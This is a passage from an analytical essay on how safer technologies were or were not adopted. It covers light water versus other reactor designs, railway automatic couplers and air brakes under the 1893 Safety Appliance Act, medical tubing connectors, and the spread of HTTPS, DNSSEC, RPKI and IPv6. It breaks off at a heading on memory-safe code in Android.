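| Carolinas-Virginia Tube Reactor | Heavy water | Delays and operating problems |

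This weakens the idea that light water won only through luck and subsidy. When General Electric made its fixed-price offer in 1963, the commission's alternatives to light water were late, broken or unfinished. A utility that chose light water that year made a reasonable choice. If the alternatives would have done better with more work, nobody could have known it yet, so the choice was at worst what Liebowitz and Margolis call second-degree path dependence.

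But the tests gave limited evidence, because most of the alternatives got only one demonstration plant each, while light water had the navy's ships as well. Hallam's designers had departed from a smaller sodium reactor that had worked well, so Hallam's failures may have been due more to those changes than to the type. This matches Cowan's later learning model, in which a few bad early results can end the trials of a good design. One of the light water plants, Pathfinder, also failed and never entered commercial service, but the commission could judge the type by several others.

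The programme also hardly tested the reactors Cowan's argument depends on. Its only high-temperature gas-cooled plant, Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, opened in 1967, after the rush of orders had begun. Its heavy water plant was small and had little in common with the stations Canada later built in large numbers. The failures of American sodium and organic reactors therefore do not show that Candu or British gas graphite reactors would have failed.

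The commission's handling of the Fermi plant is the clearest evidence about safety. An earlier experimental breeder reactor had melted down in 1955, and the commission's own safety advisers wanted more research before anyone built a larger one. But the commission's contract with the builders took effect before the licensing hearings were over. The commission was responsible for both promoting and regulating nuclear power, and here it put promotion first. The accident at the plant then counted against breeder reactors in general. In a talk Cowan quotes, the British nuclear engineer Christopher Hinton described a similar case, in which the boiler of an early high-pressure steam engine blew up and killed eight men. Hinton believed the explosion had set the steam engine back by many years.

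Military needs also complicate Cowan's account. According to Nuclear Engineering International, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely, in the first decade of civilian nuclear power, to dominate because operators could refuel them without shutting down, which made them good at producing plutonium for bombs. Heavy water reactors had the same advantage. All three types thus got their start from military buyers, who were not looking for the safest way to supply a city.

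### Later records and new orders

The performance gap that Cowan reported has since narrowed or closed. American reactors, nearly all of them light water, ran at less than 60% of capacity in 1980 and have run at about 90% since the early 2000s. The advanced gas-cooled reactor, Britain's second generation of gas graphite designs, had a very poor start but, by Cowan's account, had been more reliable than other types since the mid-1980s.

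Light water reactors have improved, which undermines the claim that they were bound to perform worse. The improvement is still consistent with Cowan's account of how they got ahead, because in his theory the leading design keeps improving through use. Nobody knows how well heavy water or gas graphite reactors would perform after the same amount of time and money.

The accidents did not lead buyers to switch reactor types either. Nuclear Engineering International argues that a loss of confidence in light water reactors is more likely to end nuclear construction altogether than to help another type. It also points out that regulators wrote their rules while light water reactors were taking over. In countries that follow the detailed American approach, a company with a different type of reactor has to show that it meets requirements written for light water reactors. Safety standards can therefore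 protect an established design from competition with one that might be safer.

Light water reactors still lead in recent licensing, but they are no longer the only design moving forward. In April 2025, Canada's regulator allowed Ontario Power Generation to start building a small boiling water reactor at Darlington, next to four Candus. Ontario, the province with the most experience of heavy water, had chosen light water for its next plant. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved NuScale's small light water design that May. In December, its staff completed a favourable safety review of TerraPower's sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming, whose design is distantly related to that of the reactor that melted at Fermi.

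Ontario's choice is what one would expect whether light water had become the better product or was locked in. A buyer today gets more suppliers, more fuel makers and a more familiar licensing process with light water, whatever its merits in 1955. TerraPower's progress shows that the rules don't keep other reactor types out completely, though the company had government money and a very rich founder, Bill Gates.

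Severe accidents are so rare that accident records won't show which reactor type is safer any time soon. Even if one type averaged one severe accident every 10,000 reactor-years, 400 such reactors would have a 37% chance of running for 25 years without any.

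## Railway equipment and medical connectors

Accident records are much fuller for railway couplers than for reactors, because coupling cars injured thousands of American workers a year in the 1890s. The safer coupler protected them only if it fitted the couplers on other companies' cars. Hospital tubing, by contrast, is safer when some fittings are incompatible, because a universal fitting lets someone join a feeding tube to a line that leads into a vein.

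### Couplers on shared freight cars

In the 1870s American railways joined freight cars with a link and pin. As an engine pushed two cars together, a worker stood between them, guided an iron loop into a socket on the oncoming car and dropped a pin through it. To separate the cars, he stepped in again and pulled a pin out. If his attention lapsed for a moment, he could lose a finger, a hand or his life, according to Linda Hall Library's *Evolution of Couplers and Brakes on 19th Century Railroads*. The space he stood in, between the heavy blocks beside the coupler, ranged from 12½ to 28 inches in an 1879 survey of five railways cited by the railway heritage site ORHF.

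Coupling accidents killed 310 trainmen and injured 8,753 in 1893, according to *The Federal Railroad Safety Program* (McDonald, 1993), a history written for the government's rail safety agency. These accidents injured about one trainman in 20 that year.

Eli Janney, a shop clerk in Virginia, patented a safer railway coupler in 1873. It works like two hands with hooked fingers and locks by itself when the cars meet. One railway tested it in 1874 and fitted it to 152 passenger cars within four years, but kept links and pins on its 5,000 freight cars. Its parent company, the Pennsylvania Railroad, also used the coupler only on passenger cars. Invention & Technology's *The Strongest Handshake In The World* explains that passenger cars rarely left their owner's lines. Freight cars travelled over many companies' lines so that nobody had to unload and reload goods.

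An automatic coupler does little for the worker if the next car has a link and pin, because he must still go between the cars. If a share s of all freight cars have automatic couplers and trains mix cars at random, only s² of couplings are automatic. With half of all cars converted, a quarter of couplings would be automatic. A railway that owned 5% of the country's cars and converted all of them would get an automatic coupling only once in every 20 times it joined one of them to another car. In practice, a company's own cars met each other more often than random mixing implies, but the first company to convert would still have paid the full cost for a small part of the benefit.

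### How the car builders chose a shape

Railways also had too many couplers to choose from. Inventors had patented more than 900 by 1875 and more than 4,000 by 1887. In 1884 Massachusetts passed a law requiring approved safety couplers on new and repaired freight cars. But its regulators approved several kinds, and railways had fitted only 5,000 by 1888. In 1886 the Master Car Builders' Association, a society of managers who bought and repaired railway cars, was still advising companies to wait for a better design, according to Scientific American's *Car Builders Perplexed About Car Couplers*.

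The association tested the leading designs and chose the Janney type in 1887. Hibberd (1903), in *Automatic Couplers*, stresses that it standardized the main dimensions and the outline of the faces that hook together, not Janney's own product, and left each manufacturer to design the hinge and lock. In 1888 the company that made Janney's coupler gave up part of its patent rights so that competitors could make compatible couplers without paying for a licence. By 1903 American railways used about 80 versions, all of which could couple with one another.

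The new coupler could also be joined to an old link and pin, which made it a gateway between the two designs. Railways could convert a few cars at a time and still use them with the rest of the fleet. But workers still had to go between the cars for each mixed coupling, so the gateway did not make those couplings safer.

The association chose a standard but could only recommend it, and in 1888 fewer than a tenth of freight cars had safety couplers. Invention & Technology describes everyone as waiting for everyone else, which is the excess inertia that Farrell and Saloner modelled.

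### Why passenger trains got air brakes first

Air brakes spread quickly on passenger trains without a federal mandate. Before them, brakemen went from car to car turning hand wheels, walking along the roofs on freight trains. George Westinghouse's automatic brake let the driver stop the whole train from the locomotive. Compressed air in a pipe along the train held the brakes off, so they came on when the driver released the air or when the train broke apart and let it escape.

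By 1889, 95% of passenger locomotives and 92% of passenger cars had automatic air brakes, but under 8% of freight cars did. *Air Brakes for Freight Trains* (Usselman, 1984) cites these figures from Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) records. Railroads had completed most of the passenger conversion by about 1877.

A passenger train that failed to stop could kill the railway's customers, and McDonald notes that newspaper reports of wrecks frightened some people out of travelling by train. On freight trains, the danger fell mainly on brakemen. According to Aldrich's *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970*, falls from cars and collisions with overhead obstructions killed 3.25 trainmen per thousand in 1889, nearly twice the rate for coupling cars.

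These deaths cost the companies very little. Courts usually rejected a claim if the worker had accepted the risk, was partly at fault or had been hurt by a fellow employee. Aldrich estimates that a worker's death cost a railway perhaps $200 before a stricter liability law of 1908. At that rate, the 310 coupling deaths of 1893 cost $62,000, while railway lobbyists said fitting couplers and brakes would cost $25 million to $30 million. Injuries added to this cost, but probably not enough to close the gap.

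Ownership made the difference larger. A company could equip its own passenger trains and get the whole benefit. A freight train included other companies' cars, and one car without an air pipe cut off the air brakes on every car behind it. If half the cars had air brakes and were placed at random, the driver would control the brakes on an average of only one car before the first unequipped one. If 90% had them, the average would be nine. Crews could move the equipped cars to the front, but that took time. There were also about 40 times as many freight cars as passenger cars to convert.

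Speed was worth more on passenger trains, some of which ran at 50 or 60 miles an hour by the late 1880s. Managers disagreed about whether faster freight trains would be profitable. But the Pennsylvania Railroad bought air brakes for cars that carried livestock, a valuable cargo, and fast freight lines used them too. Several western railways with mountain routes also adopted them early. By 1891, 75 to 80% of the Northern Pacific's freight cars had air brakes, according to source notes published by Stanford University.

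Railways also had a technical reason to wait. In trials on the Burlington railway in 1886 and 1887, the brakes at the back of a long freight train came on well after those at the front, so the rear cars ran into the ones ahead. Westinghouse solved this in late 1887 with a larger pipe and a faster valve. The economic historian Albert Fishlow argued that the delay was rational because air brakes raised productivity less than other inventions. Usselman replies that managers at the time did not know what the economic effects would be.

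### The Safety Appliance Act

By the early 1890s many railways preferred one federal rule to conflicting state laws, although managers still lobbied quietly against compulsory equipment. In March 1893 Congress passed the Safety Appliance Act, formally *An act to promote the safety of employees and travelers upon railroads*. It banned cars from interstate traffic after 1 January 1898 unless they had couplers that locked on impact and that workers could release without going between the cars. Each train also needed enough air-braked cars for the driver to control its speed without hand brakes. Each violation carried a $100 fine.

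The car builders had already solved the compatibility problem, so Congress could use the Act to specify what the equipment had to do and leave the choice of coupler design to the industry. Two other clauses changed the incentives. Under one, a worker hurt by an illegal car no longer counted as having accepted the risk. Under the other, a railway that had equipped enough of its own cars could refuse cars from other lines if their brakes didn't work with its own. Interchange had discouraged companies from adopting safer equipment first, but this clause let early adopters put pressure on the rest.

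The railways missed the deadline. According to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Milestones Safety*, they could not afford to withdraw so many cars during an economic depression. The ICC granted extensions, and the Act did not take full effect until 1 August 1900.

| Date | Share with automatic couplers |
|---|---|
| 1889 | Under 8% |
| January 1897 | 49% |
| July 1897 | 54% |
| January 1898 | 61% |
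| July 1898 | About 70% |
| 1903 | 98.5% |
| 1910 | 99.3% |

The figures for 1889 and 1910 come from Webb's *The Economics Of Railroad Construction*, which uses the ICC's 1910 report. Hibberd's figures for 1897 and 1898 cover only the cars that railways reported. The 1903 share is calculated from the totals in *Railway Equipment*, which include locomotives.

### What happened to the workers

McDonald's yearly figures show how coupling accidents changed. The rates below divide them by the number of trainmen.

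| Year | Killed | Injured | Killed per 1,000 trainmen | Injured per 1,000 trainmen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1893 | 310 | 8,753 | 1.73 | 49 |
| 1894 | 181 | 5,539 | 1.13 | 35 |
| 1897 | 147 | 4,698 | 0.91 | 29 |
| 1900 | 188 | 3,803 | 0.98 | 20 |
| 1902 | 141 | 2,457 | 0.63 | 11 |
| 1904 | 269 | 3,506 | 1.06 | 14 |
| 1908 | 198 | 3,116 | 0.70 | 11 |

The fall in deaths is weak evidence that the automatic coupler made railways safer. More than half of the drop between 1893 and 1902 came in the first year, after the depression had cut employment but before railways had much time to convert. Deaths rose again after nearly every car had an automatic coupler. In the view of a trade journal McDonald cites, better reporting had hidden some of the improvement.

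Injuries followed adoption more closely. Between 1897 and 1902 the number of trainmen grew by 40% as business recovered, yet coupling injuries fell by almost half. Over about the same period, the share of cars with automatic couplers rose from half to nearly all. Some injuries remained because workers still sometimes had to go between the cars. If two cars met with both hooks closed, someone had to step in and open one, until manufacturers added a lever at the side of the car.

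Britain is a rough comparison because its railways kept couplings that workers fastened by hand. According to Aldrich's figures, coupling deaths among British trainmen still fell by about a fifth between 1889 and 1901, from 0.94 to 0.74 per thousand. The American rate fell by more than half, from 1.73 to 0.78. If it had followed the British trend, it would have been about 1.36 in 1901, so something specific to America accounts for roughly 60% of the fall. The automatic coupler is the obvious candidate, but it only made American workers about as safe as British workers were without it. Hibberd reports that many British engineers therefore saw no reason to switch.

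Safer equipment did not make railway work as a whole much safer. Between 1889 and 1901, deaths from coupling and braking fell by 2.17 per thousand American trainmen, but deaths from all causes fell by only 1.17 per thousand, so deaths from other causes must have risen by about one per thousand.

### How much the law did

Aldrich writes that railways began installing the new brakes and couplers after 1888 because the equipment raised productivity as well as safety. So some conversion would have happened without the Act. Still, half the cars lacked automatic couplers a year before the original deadline. The share of cars with them then rose by about 5 percentage points in the first half of 1897, 6 in the second half and more than 9 in the first half of 1898. The economic recovery also helped, but conversion was fastest just after the deadline passed.

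The railways soon went further on brakes than the law required. A second Act in 1903 required air brakes on half the cars in each train, but 81% of all cars and locomotives already had them. We would expect this after tipping, because once most cars have air brakes, a car without them is a nuisance to any train that carries it.

The car builders' choice in 1887 seems to have determined which coupler the railways used, and the Act seems to have determined how soon the reluctant railways adopted it. Neither would have worked as well alone. Without the common outline, a law could have led railways to install automatic couplers that did not fit each other, as might have happened in Massachusetts, where several kinds were approved.

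### When fitting together is the danger

The Luer fitting is a small tapered joint that connects syringes, needles and tubes. For decades hospitals used it for veins, feeding tubes, spinal injections and breathing equipment. This was convenient, since one syringe fitted nearly everything. But a patient may have a feeding tube and a line into a vein side by side. If a nurse connects the liquid food supply to the vein line by mistake, it fits, and the food flows into the blood, where it can cause infection or block the vessels of the lungs.

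*Survey results reveal tubing misconnections are common and underreported*, from ISMP, an American medication safety institute, cites a 2010 review that found 116 cases involving feeding tubes, with 21 deaths. *The lingering safety menace*, the next review, by Ethington, Volpe and colleagues (2024), found 96 more cases, of which 4% were fatal. Another review found 133 cases involving spinal and similar injections between 1999 and 2019, with 26 deaths. Hospitals do not report every error, so these counts of published cases don't show how often these errors happen. Doctors may also be more likely to write up fatal errors, so the share of deaths is a poor guide to the risk in an ordinary hospital.

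The ISO 80369 series, from the International Organization for Standardization, specifies separate connectors for high-risk medical uses. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains that the designs prevent people from connecting unrelated systems by accident or by force. Feeding equipment uses a connector sold as ENFit, and spinal equipment uses NRFit, which is 20% narrower than the Luer connector still used for veins. The standard requires parts from different manufacturers to fit together within each use, but forbids compatibility between uses.

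A hospital that switches to the new connector gets most of the safety benefit even if the hospital next door still uses the old one, because its feeding lines no longer fit vein lines. The first railway to convert, by contrast, had to wait for the others. But when patients move between hospitals with tubes already in place, staff need adapters.

An adapter is a gateway, and here it can bring back the hazard of misconnection. *ENFit Transition for Enteral Management in an Acute Care Setting* (Harding, 2025) describes a 525-bed Pennsylvania hospital where staff used adapters to join old feeding tubes to new equipment. With old and new devices mixed, someone could still draw up a medicine in the wrong kind of syringe and inject it into a vein. The hospital raised its share of compatible devices from 40% to 100% and reported no misconnections. Such errors are rare and often go unreported, so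 a single hospital might have reported none even without the change.

### Slow adoption with and without orders

People had documented problems with Luer fittings by 1968, according to *User behavior during functional testing of the ventilator*. A new connector standard began to take shape in 2010, and ISO published the parts covering feeding and spinal connectors in 2016.

British health authorities started trying to change spinal connectors before then. NHS England's *Patient Safety Alert resources to support transition to NRFit* (2017) lists earlier alerts from 2009, 2011, 2014 and 2015. NHS England set a firm deadline only in January 2024, when its *National Patient Safety Alert* gave all relevant providers a year to switch. Hospitals that ignored it risked action by the regulator. NHS England says the alert greatly improved the supply of products, although hospitals may still use Luer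 fittings where no suitable alternative exists.

Supply creates much of the network effect in this market. A hospital can't switch until it can buy every part it needs, and manufacturers have little reason to make every part until enough hospitals want them. Ireland's health service, the HSE, ordered a similar change in November 2025, with two years to complete it. In *Implementation of NRFit* (2025), the HSE predicts that prices will fall as demand grows, and warns that a hospital switching alone would find it harder and more expensive. It estimates that the new connectors might have prevented seven of 20 incidents in which Irish staff connected a drug to the wrong access point.

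In the United States, the FDA encourages manufacturers to use the new connectors but does not require it. In 2021 the suppliers' trade association, GEDSA, announced that its members were ending production of the old feeding connectors. This put pressure on hospitals to switch even though no law required it. The association's survey found that 28% of American hospitals had switched by 2018. By 2024 it estimated that conversion was above 60% in the United States and nearly 100% in Europe.

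That estimate may be too high. The association's members sell the connectors, and *Examining the Greatest Health Technology Threats of 2026*, from the patient safety organisation ECRI, says American adoption "remains low". However, ECRI assessed feeding and spinal connectors together, and the spinal ones were still new to American hospitals. The first American hospital to adopt NRFit did so in July 2024, when the suppliers put adoption at 100% in Japan and more than 65% in the United Kingdom.

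Some of the American resistance to the ENFit feeding connector came from people who thought it was less safe. KFF Health News' *Promising Greater Safety, A Tiny Widget Creates Chaos For Tube Feeders* describes a space in the syringe tip that can trap medicine. One study found that the syringes gave the wrong dose about a fifth of the time, which is especially dangerous for very small babies. The syringe maker Becton Dickinson left the trade association in 2015 over this problem. Critics also argued that ENFit would not have prevented any of 23 feeding-tube misconnections reported to the FDA between 2005 and 2016.

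Many patients who feed themselves at home put blended food through their tubes, and some found that it would not pass through the new connector's narrower opening. Others could not manage the twisting lock because of arthritis. The FDA acknowledged these problems and began testing the connectors with blended food. Home patients without an intravenous line gain almost nothing from a connector that won't fit one, so the old, wider connector may well be safer for them.

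## Security added to internet protocols

Like hospitals with the Luer fitting, internet engineers have had difficulty with security because the older design was already in use everywhere. Researchers wrote the internet's basic protocols, the shared rules by which computers exchange data, for a small network whose users trusted one another. Engineers have been adding security to those protocols ever since.

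### How TCP/IP beat OSI

The Internet Protocol (IP) gives computers addresses and moves data between them in separate packets. The Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) makes sure all the packets arrive. Researchers funded by the US Defense Department developed both protocols, together known as TCP/IP. Their main rival in the 1980s was Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a much larger set of standards that ISO began work on in 1977.

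OSI had nearly all the official support. The Internet Hall of Fame's *Untold Internet* (2015) reports that governments in almost every country opposed adopting the internet, which they saw as a non-standard American technology. Even the US government, which had paid for TCP/IP, ordered its agencies in 1988 to buy OSI-compliant computers after August 1990.

But OSI was late. IEEE Spectrum's *OSI* describes how the project's telephone engineers and computer scientists disagreed about how to send data and settled the dispute by including both methods, which made the standards larger and more complex. TCP/IP already worked, and the Defense Department had paid researchers to build it into popular operating systems. Anyone could use it for free, while makers of OSI equipment had to buy individual paper copies of the standards.

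TCP/IP also had more users. On 1 January 1983 the Defense Department's research network dropped its older protocol, so everyone on the network had to adopt TCP/IP or lose their connection. Chiappa (2013) argues in *OSI*, an email replying to the IEEE Spectrum article, that this early installed base was a major reason for OSI's failure. Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond (2026) note in *From TCP/IP to MCP* that by the early 1990s many OSI committees organised their own work over TCP/IP email. The rapid growth of the World Wide Web after 1993 made TCP/IP practically impossible to displace.

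The American purchasing order failed, unlike the Safety Appliance Act, because agencies that wanted a working network in 1990 could get one more easily with TCP/IP than with the protocols the order required. Railways in 1893 could already buy compatible automatic couplers.

Buyers compared OSI and the internet protocols on price, availability and the number of computers each would let them reach, not on safety. So few organisations ran OSI that nobody can say whether it would have been more secure.

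### A trusting network opens to the public

TCP/IP had no way to check that a packet came from its stated source address. In the late 1980s the researcher Steve Bellovin showed how an attacker could use this to impersonate a trusted computer and run commands on a computer that trusted it. In November 1988 a student's self-copying program, the Morris worm, disabled more than 6,000 computers, about a tenth of those on the internet. The worm exploited faulty programs and weak passwords more than TCP/IP, but it showed that goodwill among users was no longer enough protection.

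Millions of people outside universities joined the internet in the 1990s. They had played no part in choosing TCP/IP, but its weaknesses exposed them to attack. Attackers launched attacks from other people's computers, the problem behind Hal Varian's remark, so much of the damage was an external harm, borne by people other than those computers' owners.

### The bootstrapping problem

*Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) addressed the difficulty of starting such a retrofit. Early adopters may pay the full cost and gain little, like the first railway to fit automatic couplers to its freight cars.

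Suppose a secure protocol costs each adopter 5 units. Each adopter gains 2 units whatever others do, plus up to 10 more in proportion to the share of others who have adopted it. The gain exceeds the cost only when more than 30% of others have adopted, because 2 + 10 × 0.3 = 5. With cost c, private gain v and maximum shared gain w, the threshold is (c − v)/w.

A free tool that cut the cost to 3 would lower the threshold to 10%, and a penalty of 3 units for staying insecure would remove the threshold. A protocol can also start inside one organisation. A company that installs SSH, a protocol for secure remote login, on its own machines benefits without waiting for anyone else.

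If w is zero, there is no bootstrapping problem. People adopt when v is greater than c, and slow adoption must have some other cause. The four retrofits below differ greatly in the size of w. IPv6 is not mainly a security measure, so it helps show whether security protocols are unusually slow to spread.

| Protocol | What it does | Who pays | Who benefits | Does one adopter gain alone? | Latest adoption figure |
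|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTTPS | Encrypts web traffic | Websites | Visitors and websites | Yes, since browsers already support it | 97% to over 99% of Chrome's visits to public sites |
| DNSSEC | Signs domain records | Domain owners, their hosts and lookup services | Anyone looking up the domain | Only where others check signatures | 5% of generic domains |
| RPKI | Checks claims about routes | Address holders and network operators | Address holders and people sending them traffic | Only where others check or sign | 70% of routes |
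| IPv6 | Supplies more addresses | Networks and websites | Networks short of addresses | A little, but they must usually keep IPv4 too | About 50% of users |

The figures count different things, so they do not rank the four protections precisely. They also measure how widely people use each one, not how much harm it has prevented.

### Twenty years of HTTPS

HTTP, the protocol that browsers use to fetch web pages, sends everything unencrypted. Anyone who controls a network along the way, such as the wifi in a café, can read a page or change it. HTTPS encrypts the connection and requires a certificate, in which a company called a certificate authority vouches that the server belongs to the domain in the address bar.

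Engineers had finished the HTTPS specification by 2000, but for years few sites used it except to take payments, where card industry rules required it. In 2017 half of the most popular websites still used HTTP by default, and most smaller ones did not offer HTTPS.

Bootstrapping explains little of this delay. Browsers could already use HTTPS, so a site that adopted it protected its visitors immediately, even if no other site did. Some sites did have to wait for partners, such as advertising companies, to offer their content over HTTPS. But Bucknall and colleagues mainly blame the price of certificates and a setup process that even experts found difficult. The site had to pay for the certificate and do the setup, while much of the harm from an intercepted connection fell on its visitors.

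Three changes encouraged websites to adopt HTTPS. Let's Encrypt began issuing free certificates automatically. Browsers started warning people about insecure sites, so those sites risked losing visitors. The US government required all federal websites to support HTTPS by the end of 2016.

HTTPS then spread quickly. Its share of page visits in Chrome rose from about 30–45% in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020 (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025, *HTTPS by default*). Because the changes overlapped, we can't tell from these figures how much each one contributed. The free certificates and the warnings probably contributed more than the federal rule, which covered only a small part of the web.

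### How browser makers changed the default

After 2020, progress nearly stopped. Much of the remaining HTTP traffic goes to private addresses, such as a home router's settings page. Many networks use the same private address, so no certificate authority can establish who owns it. Other sites used HTTP only to redirect visitors to an HTTPS page. The redirect happened too quickly for Chrome to label the connection "Not Secure", but an attacker could still hijack it.

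In 2022, Google added a stricter, optional setting that made Chrome try HTTPS first and ask permission before opening a public site without it. Google turned this on for more than a billion users of an enhanced protection mode in 2026, and by October it was on by default for everyone. DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026) explain in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* that people often missed the old label, which appeared only after Chrome had connected insecurely.

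Waiting had made the change much less disruptive. Warning people before every insecure visit would have interrupted more than half of all visits in 2015, but about one in 50 ten years later. Chrome also doesn't keep warning people about an insecure site they visit regularly. In a trial, the typical user saw fewer than one warning a week.

Other browsers already had similar settings (Android Authority, *Say goodbye to unsafe websites as Chrome makes key decision*, 2025), but Chrome's size made its default matter more. Browser makers were also well placed to favour the safer design because their users got the protection while website owners paid most of the cost of converting.

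Google can now move much faster. On 3 December 2026, Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced that from 15 March 2027 Chrome would stop trusting certificate authority keys that use P-256, a widely used cryptographic method. That gives affected sites just over three months to replace their certificates before Chrome shows visitors a full-page warning.

The announcement followed a call from the US National Security Agency for an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography, which should resist attacks by quantum computers. The agency cited recent discoveries by AI companies that affect the security of some encryption now in use. The call surprised the security expert Bruce Schneier because the replacement algorithms are all relatively new (Schneier, 2026, *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*). Some former government experts see the moves more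 as preparation for an uncertain future than as a response to a serious break in encryption (Johnson, 2026, *NIST mulls more ‘aggressive’ timeline on PQC migration*). A browser maker can set a deadline for much of the web while experts still disagree about the danger.

### DNSSEC and the power of hosting companies

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates a name such as example.com into a server's numerical address. An attacker who forges a DNS record can send visitors to the wrong server. With DNSSEC, introduced in 2005, a domain's owner signs its records, and the resolver (the server that looks up names for users) checks the signatures.

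DNSSEC protects a lookup only if the domain is signed and the user's resolver checks the signatures. In 2025 the validation rate was 36%, but only 7% of domains had a working chain of signatures, according to APNIC's *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026). In Ghana, about 99% of measured users can have signatures checked, but the national .gh domain is not signed (CircleID's *DNSSEC in Ghana*).

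A query gets full protection only if it requests DNSSEC and reaches a signed domain, so the two shares multiply, as with railway couplers. Data from the internet company Cloudflare, summarised in TechnologyChecker's *DNSSEC Adoption Q3 2026* (2026), show that about 10% of queries request DNSSEC and about 8% reach signed domains. If the two were unrelated, 0.8% of queries would get full protection. The actual figure for August 2026 was 0.54%.

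DNSSEC adoption looks like a bootstrapping problem, and signing rates also vary enormously between hosting companies. CircleID's *How DNS Hosting Defaults Shape DNSSEC Adoption* reports that only 5.0% of 257 million domains checked in October 2026 were secured with DNSSEC, and that most of those were at a few hosts. The check covered endings such as .com but not national ones such as .uk.

| Host | Secure domains | How customers get DNSSEC |
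|---|---|---|
| Squarespace | 97% | Apparently on by default |
| Spaceship | 89% | On by default |
| Wix | 16% | Paid extra |
| Cloudflare | 2.3% | Free, but customers must turn it on |
| Namecheap | 1.6% | Free, but customers must turn it on |
| GoDaddy | 0.3% | A few free credits, then paid |

All these hosts' customers depend on the same resolvers, so a shortage of resolvers that check signatures can't explain why 97% of one host's domains are secure and only 0.3% of another's. Some customers may choose a host because it offers DNSSEC, but probably too few to produce a gap this large, and the default seems to matter much more. GoDaddy hosts 47.1 million of the domains, and if 89% of those were secure, as at Spaceship, the overall share would rise from 5% to about 21%.

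GoDaddy would have to handle any resulting outages and customer complaints, while most of the benefit would go to people visiting its customers' sites. Bundling therefore improves safety only if the company that controls the default has a reason to choose the safer option.

### Whether DNSSEC is worth using

A simpler explanation for low adoption is that DNSSEC may not be worth the trouble for many domain owners. If a domain's keys and records stop matching, people whose resolvers check DNSSEC signatures can't reach it. CircleID's *DNSSEC Doesn't Need a Better Story* suggests that adoption is low because DNSSEC is still too hard to turn on and keep running.

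Only 9.46% of 698 registrars, the companies that sell domain names, use DNSSEC on their own domains, according to CircleID's *Registrars Must Offer DNSSEC, but Fewer Than One in Ten Use It*. Registrars have to offer DNSSEC and should know how to run it, so ignorance can't be what holds them all back.

Outages also count as harm. Suppose a small shop has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an attack that would cost it $10,000 and that DNSSEC would stop. Without DNSSEC, its expected loss is $10 a year. If signing its domain with DNSSEC brings a 1 in 50 chance each year of an outage costing $1,000, the expected loss is $20, so leaving the domain unsigned is safer. If better tools cut the chance of an outage to 1 in 500, the expected loss from outages falls to $2 and signing becomes safer.

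Several national registries, including those for Switzerland and Sweden, now automatically update the records DNSSEC needs. Registries for generic endings need approval to do the same from ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system. These endings include .com, which has 42% of all domains. CircleID's *Common Beliefs About DNSSEC Put to the Test* (2026) argues that DNSSEC's reputation still reflects its troubled early years.

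HTTPS has also reduced the need for DNSSEC. A forged DNS record can send someone to a fake server, but the browser will normally show a warning if the server lacks a valid certificate. The attacker might still use forged records to trick a certificate authority into issuing one. Under an industry rule that took effect on 15 March 2026, authorities may not treat a DNSSEC validation error as permission to issue a certificate (quoted in Katerbarg, 2026, *SERVFAIL and the DNSSEC requirements*). Domain owners who sign their DNS records therefore now get some protection even if users' resolvers never check the signatures.

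### RPKI and false routes

The separate networks that make up the internet use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce which addresses they can reach. BGP has no built-in check on whether these announcements are true. In February 2008, Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube inside Pakistan by announcing some of YouTube's addresses as its own. Its provider passed the announcement on, and YouTube traffic from around the world went to Pakistan for about two hours.

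RPKI lets the holder of a block of addresses publish a signed record of which networks may announce it. Other networks can then reject announcements that don't match. These records cover only where a route begins, so an attacker can still lie about the path to a permitted network.

In September 2026, 70.3% of routes had valid records, up from 54.0% a year earlier, according to IPinfo's *RPKI Now Protects 70% of Internet Routes* (2026). A typical valid route reached 596 of the monitoring points IPinfo used, compared with 595 for a route with no record and two for a route that failed the check. Some invalid routes may have spread poorly for other reasons, but the difference is very large. Of the four cases, this one comes closest to showing reduced harm.

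RPKI had a bootstrapping problem. When registries began issuing certificates in 2011, signed records helped little because few networks checked them. A network that signs its records today is protected by all the others that check. But a network has less reason to check routes itself once its neighbours reject false ones before passing them on, so it may rely on their checks instead.

The growth figures don't look much like tipping, though. Nearly 60% of last year's gain, measured by addresses, came from China, where the share of addresses in valid routes rose from 3.7% to 83.0%. A change that fast suggests decisions by a few large organisations. In the rest of the world the share rose by 5.2 percentage points, slightly less than the year before. If each adoption made others much more likely, growth should have sped up there too.

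### IPv6 as a comparison

The older version of the Internet Protocol, IPv4, has only about 4.3 billion addresses. Engineers standardised IPv6 in 1998 to provide vastly more. By 2013 IPv6 carried about 1% of internet traffic, and it now serves about half of users.

IPv6 isn't backward compatible with IPv4, so an organisation that adopts it can't just switch IPv4 off. A website available only over IPv6 would lose visitors who have only IPv4. Official guidance from 2004 was for operators to keep every domain's records reachable over IPv4, which Huston (2026) sums up in *Measuring DNS over IPv6* as "Don't stop using IPv4 yet!" Early adopters therefore had the expense of running both systems, while other networks could put off the change by having many devices share one IPv4 address.

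Slow adoption isn't unique to security. IPv6 took 28 years to reach half of users, while HTTPS reached nearly all web visits in about 20. The comparison is imperfect because running IPv6 alongside IPv4 is a much bigger job than installing a certificate, but it is evidence against the idea that secure protocols spread slowly mainly because buyers undervalue safety.

The adoption problem that Ozment and Schechter describe fits IPv6 and the early years of RPKI best. It explains some of DNSSEC's slow start, but not the differences between hosts, and it explains little about HTTPS. Which remedy will work depends on whether a protocol has this problem. Free certificates helped HTTPS because each site could benefit without waiting for others. Free IPv6 equipment would have helped less, since adopters would still have needed IPv4 to reach everyone who hadn't switched.

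Backward compatibility can also preserve the weakness a retrofit was meant to remove, because an attacker can still try the old method. Adapters in hospitals can create the same problem. Chrome could begin asking users' permission before making HTTP connections only because so few remained. Bucknall and colleagues warn that the Model Context Protocol could become harder to secure as more systems use it.

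## Safer products that dominant firms adopted or refused

Google could push the web towards HTTPS because it controlled the default settings of Chrome, a very popular browser. Large firms have had similar power over safer designs that outsiders invented. Google and WhatsApp built such designs into their own products, and the payment card networks used their rules to make banks and shops adopt one. The leading makers of table saws turned one down.

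### Memory-safe code in Android

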